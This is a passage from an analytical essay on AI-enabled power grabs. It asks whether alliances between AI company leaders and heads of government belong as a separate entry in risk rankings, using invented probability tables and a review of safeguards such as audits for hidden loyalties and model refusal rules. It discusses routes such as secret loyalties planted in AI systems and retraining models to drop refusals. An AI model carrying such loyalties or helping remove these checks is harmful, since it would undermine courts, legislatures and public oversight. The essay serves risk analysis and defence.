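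An alliance also doesn't need to last long to do permanent damage. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that it has a 5% chance of breaking down each month. It would last only 20 months on average, but it would have a 74% chance of surviving for six months. If that were long enough for the partners to put AI systems loyal to them into the police and the army and to stop obeying the courts, a later split would decide only which of them kept that power.

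Germany's industrialists had some warning that Hitler's government would dismantle democracy. On 20 February 1933, at the meeting where they set up a campaign fund of three million marks, Hermann Göring told them that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. On 23 March, 52 days after Hitler became chancellor, parliament gave his government the power to make laws without parliamentary approval. By the summer, the unions and all parties except the Nazis were gone. Thyssen broke with Hitler six years later, when no court or newspaper in Germany could have helped him.

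## Should rankings of likely power seekers list these coalitions separately?

An alliance between an AI company leader and a head of government could do permanent damage even if it lasted only a few months, so anyone who ranks possible power seekers has to decide where to put it. There is no agreed ranking. Researchers have published a few lists of people who might use AI to seize power, along with some rough estimates, but the best-known lists have no entry for this kind of alliance.

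### Existing lists and estimates

Davidson and colleagues' list of project leaders, heads of state and military officials is the closest to a standard one. For takeovers by military force, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a country's enemies, people at the companies that build its military, and people who already hold political power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has only two categories, corporate and state. It describes companies gaining power through data and computing power, and states through surveillance and automated administration, but predicts much the same result for everyone else.

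The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assessed risks rather than people. One risk, the centralisation of power, covers problems ranging from dominant companies to the gap between rich and poor countries. An anonymous expert illustrated it with three private AI companies that gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. This is close to an executive-state coalition, although the companies seem to want only money.

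The two published guesses are for different events. The AI Futures Project gives a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. The team adds that the chance is higher if small groups count too, but gives no figure for them. Davidson gives a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by anyone. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with him, also gives 10%, over the next 30 years.

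Subtracting one estimate from the other won't show how much is left for coalitions, because the AI Futures range covers one kind of plotter anywhere in the world, while Davidson's total covers every kind of plotter in the United States. The estimates also have different conditions. If we use Davidson's similar figure for a takeover by AI itself to remove the AI Futures assumption, the AI Futures range would be 1.8% to 18%, and the top of that range is well above Davidson's total.

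Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, came closer to describing a coalition in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, some AI companies, chip suppliers and their home governments pull far ahead of everyone else, as if a few organisations had suddenly grown 10 or 100 times larger. They turn public opinion against their opponents and win over other powerful people by giving them what they want. Elections continue, but political parties use the companies' biased AI to help pick candidates, who then compete over handouts while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Hadshar said this group could be executives, officials or a mixture, such as the central committee of an international AI project. Her scenario shows how company and state could gain power together without a coup, although it doesn't involve a deal between two people.

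### What a separate entry would add

The simplest argument for a separate entry is that the pair can do more together than its members can separately. In the earlier invented example with three hurdles, the pair's chance of success was more than three times the sum of the members' solo chances. The best reply is that this advantage disappears if the head of government can get AI that he can change without a partner. The events of 2026 don't settle whether he can, because the US government isn't known to have tried to retrain a model against its maker's wishes.

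Another reason to list them separately is that neither partner has to be very ambitious. A company leader may only want land, chip licences and fewer inspections, and a president may only want AI tools that his opponents don't have. Each trade makes sense to both of them, and after enough trades, courts and legislatures may be unable to stop them. Somebody looking for one ambitious person with a plan could miss this, and so could other powerful people. Hadshar doubts that they will easily distinguish ordinary collusion between business elites from a change that permanently takes away their power.

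However, if modest motives are enough, harmless deals will be very common too, so the separate entry is useful only if some signs are common in dangerous deals but rare in harmless ones. Suppose one deal in 100 is dangerous, and quick permits appear in 90% of dangerous deals and 30% of harmless ones. A deal with quick permits then has only a 3% chance of being dangerous. If a sign appeared in 90% of dangerous deals but only 2% of harmless ones, a deal with that sign would have a 31% chance of being dangerous.

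Perhaps rankings should list these coalitions separately, because a coalition may leave different signs than either partner acting alone. A company leader acting alone has to hide things, such as the deletion of training logs or a private copy of the model without safeguards. A head of government acting alone has to overcome a supplier's objections, often in public. In a coalition the supplier may not object, so an observer would look instead for restrictions that disappear from a contract without a dispute, or for a government review that holds up only a rival's model. The evidence would be stronger if the government also dropped an investigation of the company in the same month.

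A sceptic can reply that anyone who watches a president carefully will also watch his suppliers. But an observer who sees the company as a check on the president will be reassured when the two get along, and will be wrong to be if they are partners.

### Reasons to leave it out

Perhaps the coalition is only a head of government with a supplier. Rulers have always bought weapons, and nobody lists a dictator and his arms manufacturer as a joint candidate. Whether an AI company counts as a partner or a supplier should depend on whether the ruler can replace it. By that test, the events of 2026 favour treating the company as a supplier, because OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds some further support by predicting that governments and political factions will target AI companies, because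 the companies decide who can use the most capable models and no clear rules govern the choice. A government that captured a company would control it rather than share power with it.

But the head of government isn't always the senior member. At the end of the AI Futures story, Chinese diplomats settle matters with the company's chief executive first, and the president only attends a ceremony afterwards. Describing this coalition as a head of government with a supplier would misidentify who is in charge.

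Another objection is that nearly every coup involves allies, so listing each coalition separately would make the ranking too long to be much use. Four kinds of actor, say company leaders, heads of government, military officers and foreign states, would give 15 possible entries: four for one kind acting alone, six pairs, four groups of three and one group of all four. The AI Futures team is also unsure whether small groups are a greater danger than individuals. More conspirators have more ways to attack and leave fewer people to blow the whistle, but powerful AI may make human allies unnecessary. The team also thinks many of today's best-known authoritarian regimes look like one-person takeovers, in which the helpers knew little of the overall plan.

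The list doesn't need all 15 entries, though. It could include a combination only if its members are much more dangerous together than apart and if stopping them takes different safeguards. Several officers plotting together don't need their own entry, since "military officials" already covers them. A president and a general might well deserve one, in which case the list should include them alongside a president and an AI company leader. AI could also make the company leader a more important ally by replacing the others, since a president with obedient machines to do the work of soldiers and clerks may need only the person who can supply those machines.

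The objection from probability is that each extra condition makes a plot less likely, so one that needs both a willing president and a willing company leader can't be more likely than one that needs only a willing president. This is correct if the second category includes the first, but a ranking compares attempts with a company leader's help to attempts without it. Suppose a president has a 6% chance of trying to seize power with AI, with or without such help. The chance that he tries with help can't exceed 6%, but it could still be higher than the chance that he tries without it. The objection is still a useful warning, because people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one and may therefore overestimate the chance of a plot between a president and a billionaire.

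The last objection is that most of the recent evidence comes from one US administration. A few years of dealings between Trump and a handful of businessmen can't show what most presidents would do. The cases from Indonesia, Germany and Russia show that rulers and rich men formed alliances long before Trump, but none of those alliances involved AI.

The entry might also turn a general problem into an argument about Trump. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she first wrote its problem profile about AI-enabled coups, then changed the topic to extreme power concentration, partly because discussing coups seemed more likely to start a political fight. A joint entry would need the same care, and its title should preferably not name a president.

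Listing these coalitions separately is most useful for countries where a president needs a company's help and the company can refuse. Davidson told Filan that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. Company leaders in such countries can hardly refuse, so a separate entry would add little there. A ruler whose country has no frontier AI company might have a foreign partner. Filan and Davidson discussed whether companies could decline to sell to countries at risk of a coup, or sell them only models with guardrails against one. Davidson thought refusing would only delay the problem, because China would eventually build powerful AI and sell it to autocracies.

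### A ranking with invented figures

A ranking needs both the chance that somebody tries and the chance of success if they do, for each candidate. Both sets of numbers here are invented, and the chances of success are taken from the three-hurdle example.

| Candidate | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success if tried | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader alone | 2% | 0.027 | 0.054% |
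| Head of government alone | 5% | 0.08 | 0.40% |
| Coalition | 1% | 0.36 | 0.36% |

The coalition accounts for one in eight attempts but 44% of the successes. It ranks a close second to the head of government, but its rank depends heavily on the chance of a joint attempt. If that chance is above about 1.1%, the coalition moves into first place. If it is below 0.15%, the coalition falls behind the company leader and hardly matters. Nobody knows the chance well enough to rule out either result.

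The ranking also depends on other assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time while keeping the same chances of an attempt. The last column gives the chance of a joint attempt above which the coalition would rank first.

| Assumption | Company leader | Head of government | Coalition | Coalition first above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.054% | 0.40% | 0.36% | 1.1% |
| Exposure ends 20% of solo attempts and 36% of joint ones | 0.043% | 0.32% | 0.23% | 1.4% |
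| Whoever clears the hardest hurdle clears them all | 0.20% | 1.0% | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| Head of government's access rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.054% | 1.2% | 0.36% | 3.3% |

The coalition stays second in every row, but it falls much further behind if the head of government can get the AI without help. Better evidence about access would therefore improve this ranking more than further argument about anyone's character.

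The word "attempt" is also hard to apply to partners who start with modest aims, because they may drift towards unchecked power without ever deciding to seize it. Analysts could reasonably date the attempt from the first time the partners use AI to get around a court or legislature. By that definition, none of the recent American cases counts as a joint attempt, as far as anyone knows.

### Whose cooperation did the plot need?

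A joint entry makes it easy to count the same plot twice. Someone estimating the danger from heads of government might include plots helped by a company, which gives 0.76% in the original example. The same person might then estimate the danger from company leaders and include plots helped by a president, which gives 0.414%. These add up to 1.174%, but the true total is 0.814%, because both figures include the coalition's 0.36%.

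Assigning each scenario to the smallest group whose cooperation it needed prevents this. Cooperation means help that people give knowingly and could have refused with consequences they could bear, so someone who was deceived or put under extreme threat doesn't count as a partner.

| Scenario | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| A president buys ordinary models, and his own engineers change whom they obey | Head of government |
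| A president needs the company's engineers for this, and its leader agrees in return for protection from regulators | Coalition |
| A president threatens to destroy a company, and its leader gives in | Head of government |
| A chief executive secretly controls the AI that advises an unsuspecting president | Company leader |
| A president and a company leader succeed only because a general holds back the army | Group of three |
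| Two partners seize power, and the president later arrests the company leader | Coalition |

The fourth row applies to the AI Futures story, in which the president and the members of the oversight committee all help the chief executive without knowing it. The last row covers unstable pairs, since a betrayal after the coup doesn't change who made the coup possible.

Some cases are hard to classify. If any of five company leaders would have helped, the president needed one of them, but no one in particular. Counting roles instead of names makes sense, so this is still a coalition. The third row also depends on what counts as a bearable cost. That differs between companies, so an outsider might classify two identical agreements differently.

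### Which safeguards would still work?

A separate entry is useful only if it would change what someone does. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and more power for people outside the company or office that controls the AI. They admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, "cannot be unilaterally removed".

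That safeguard works against a lone plotter, because a president can't rewrite a company's terms and a company can't dismiss its regulator, but it works poorly against a coalition, because the two people who must agree already do. Davidson and colleagues consider contracts between companies and governments a particularly promising safeguard, partly because they are fairly easy to arrange, but such contracts would be among the weakest safeguards against this pair.

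The first three safeguards in the table assume that company and government check each other. The others depend at least partly on someone else.

| Safeguard | Against a coalition | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of companies | Fails if the head of government controls the overseers | Officials vetted new models and approved early customers |
| Contract terms that limit government use | Fail if both sides agree to drop them | Anthropic insisted on two limits; OpenAI published only part of its contract |
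| Company refusal | Fails at the partner's company | Anthropic refused; OpenAI signed the same day |
| Courts | Survive while officials obey them | Judges blocked some measures against Anthropic and upheld another |
| Legislatures | Survive if members can see the deals | Incoming committee chairs promised investigations |
| Several suppliers | Survive if someone outside the executive insists on them | The Pentagon signed up four in 2025 and excluded one in 2026 |
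| Outside audits | Survive if neither partner controls the auditor | Companies choose their own auditors under the White House accord |
| Staff who refuse | Survive while the partners need them | OpenAI employees' objections stopped a political donation |
| Models that refuse illegitimate orders | Survive until the company retrains them | Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for their models |

The first three still have some use against a coalition. Davidson and colleagues think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If partners must first remove a contract term, they have to discuss it, and a lawyer or an engineer may notice. This works better early, before either partner has admitted to himself what the arrangement is for.

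The surviving safeguards also have gaps. Using several suppliers helps against hidden loyalties but does much less against loyalty that the president demands openly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state could fill the government with personally loyal AI even if many equally good companies were competing to supply it. This would happen if the companies didn't coordinate to refuse.

Audits for hidden loyalties have a similar gap, because an auditor would find none in a system that openly obeys the president. The auditor also needs to ask whether the system's open instructions are acceptable. Hadshar sees a possible drawback to such audits: a well-meaning company might hide a switch in its models to stop an abusive government from using them, and an audit would remove it. That drawback doesn't apply to a coalition, because the company's leader would not use the switch against his partner.

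Company staff can stop a plot only if they know about it and the plotters need their help. Opposing a political donation, as OpenAI employees did, was fairly safe. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows that AI company employees will take a public position together, but signing a letter is much easier than refusing an order on a classified project. Davidson and colleagues want secure channels for whistleblowers, and AI systems that alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Against a coalition, those alerts have to reach legislators from more than one party, because an alert that goes only to a government department would end up with one of the plotters.

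### Rules that tell a model to refuse

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic forbids the model to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic argues that past power grabs needed many soldiers, officials and ordinary employees to cooperate, and that Claude should refuse as some of them did. OpenAI likewise promises in its Model Spec not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

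In principle, this refusal is a serious threat to a coalition because it doesn't depend on either partner's good will when the order is given. But the company leader can change the rules and train the next model. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for the general versions of Claude and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A coalition would probably use specialised models, and the public might never see their instructions. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the full rules for military models with several independent groups.

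Somebody also has to decide what counts as illegitimate. O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI propose training AI to follow the law, and Hadshar supports this for government systems. That covers an order to arrest the opposition without charges, but it helps less in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. Davidson and colleagues considered training models to predict how a committee would interpret the rules, but a committee that every model obeyed could stage a coup itself. If each model instead relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole that nobody else had thought of. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the rules in advance on a huge number of unlikely cases. One useful case would be a presidential order backed by a written legal opinion and approved by the company.

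### Would anyone spend money differently?

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two projects. The first is stronger contract terms that help companies refuse a president, which would halve the risk from a head of government acting alone. The second is technical staff and AI access for the legislature, which would cut that risk by 40%. With the original figures, the contracts prevent 0.20 percentage points of risk and the legislative project prevents 0.16, so a list without coalitions favours the contracts.

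Listing the coalition separately changes the decision. If the contracts do nothing against it, they still prevent 0.20 points. But if the legislative project also reduces the danger from coalitions by 40%, it prevents another 0.144 points, for a total of about 0.30, more than the contracts do.

Stronger contracts might stop some coalitions from forming, because a company leader who can safely refuse has less reason to seek a president's protection. If they prevented about three in ten, the two projects would be roughly equal again. This possibility matters in practice because other company leaders have seen from the Anthropic dispute what a company can lose by refusing.

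Legislatures, courts and outside auditors would be worth investing in even if coalitions were ignored, since they also restrain a president acting alone. Listing coalitions separately mainly affects how much to rely on companies and governments to check each other. Measures that only shift risk from one to the other are least effective against a coalition, because the two are working together.

### Three ways to draw up the list

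A separate entry is the easiest format to understand and the best for a short list that legislators or journalists will use. For the United States, it should probably rank near the head of government, with a note that its position is a guess. But a separate entry looks more precise than the evidence allows, and it singles out one pair when others, such as a president and a general, might deserve the same treatment.

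A matrix avoids that by showing every actor alone and with each possible partner. Four kinds of actor give ten cells, not counting larger groups. This format is best for researchers, because an empty cell marks a question that nobody has examined. It would make a bad public ranking at the moment, because the examples here fill only three of the ten cells and their numbers are invented.

The third possibility is to rank routes to power rather than people. 80,000 Hours discusses power grabs, extreme wealth and interference with people's ability to understand events as routes, but doesn't rank them because the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most. Davidson and colleagues divide military takeovers further into flawed command structures, secret loyalties, hacking and the rapid secret construction of a private force. An engineer or a procurement officer would find routes most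 useful, because they would test for hidden loyalties the same way whoever planted them. Ranking routes also attracts less political argument than ranking names or offices.

However, the procurement officer can't use a ranking of routes to decide whether to trust the person who receives the test results. Someone choosing an overseer needs a list of people, and that list should include the coalition, at least in countries where a president still needs a company's help to change whom its AI obeys. If governments learn to make that change themselves, the counting rule would assign the coalition's scenarios to the head of government, and the separate entry could be removed.
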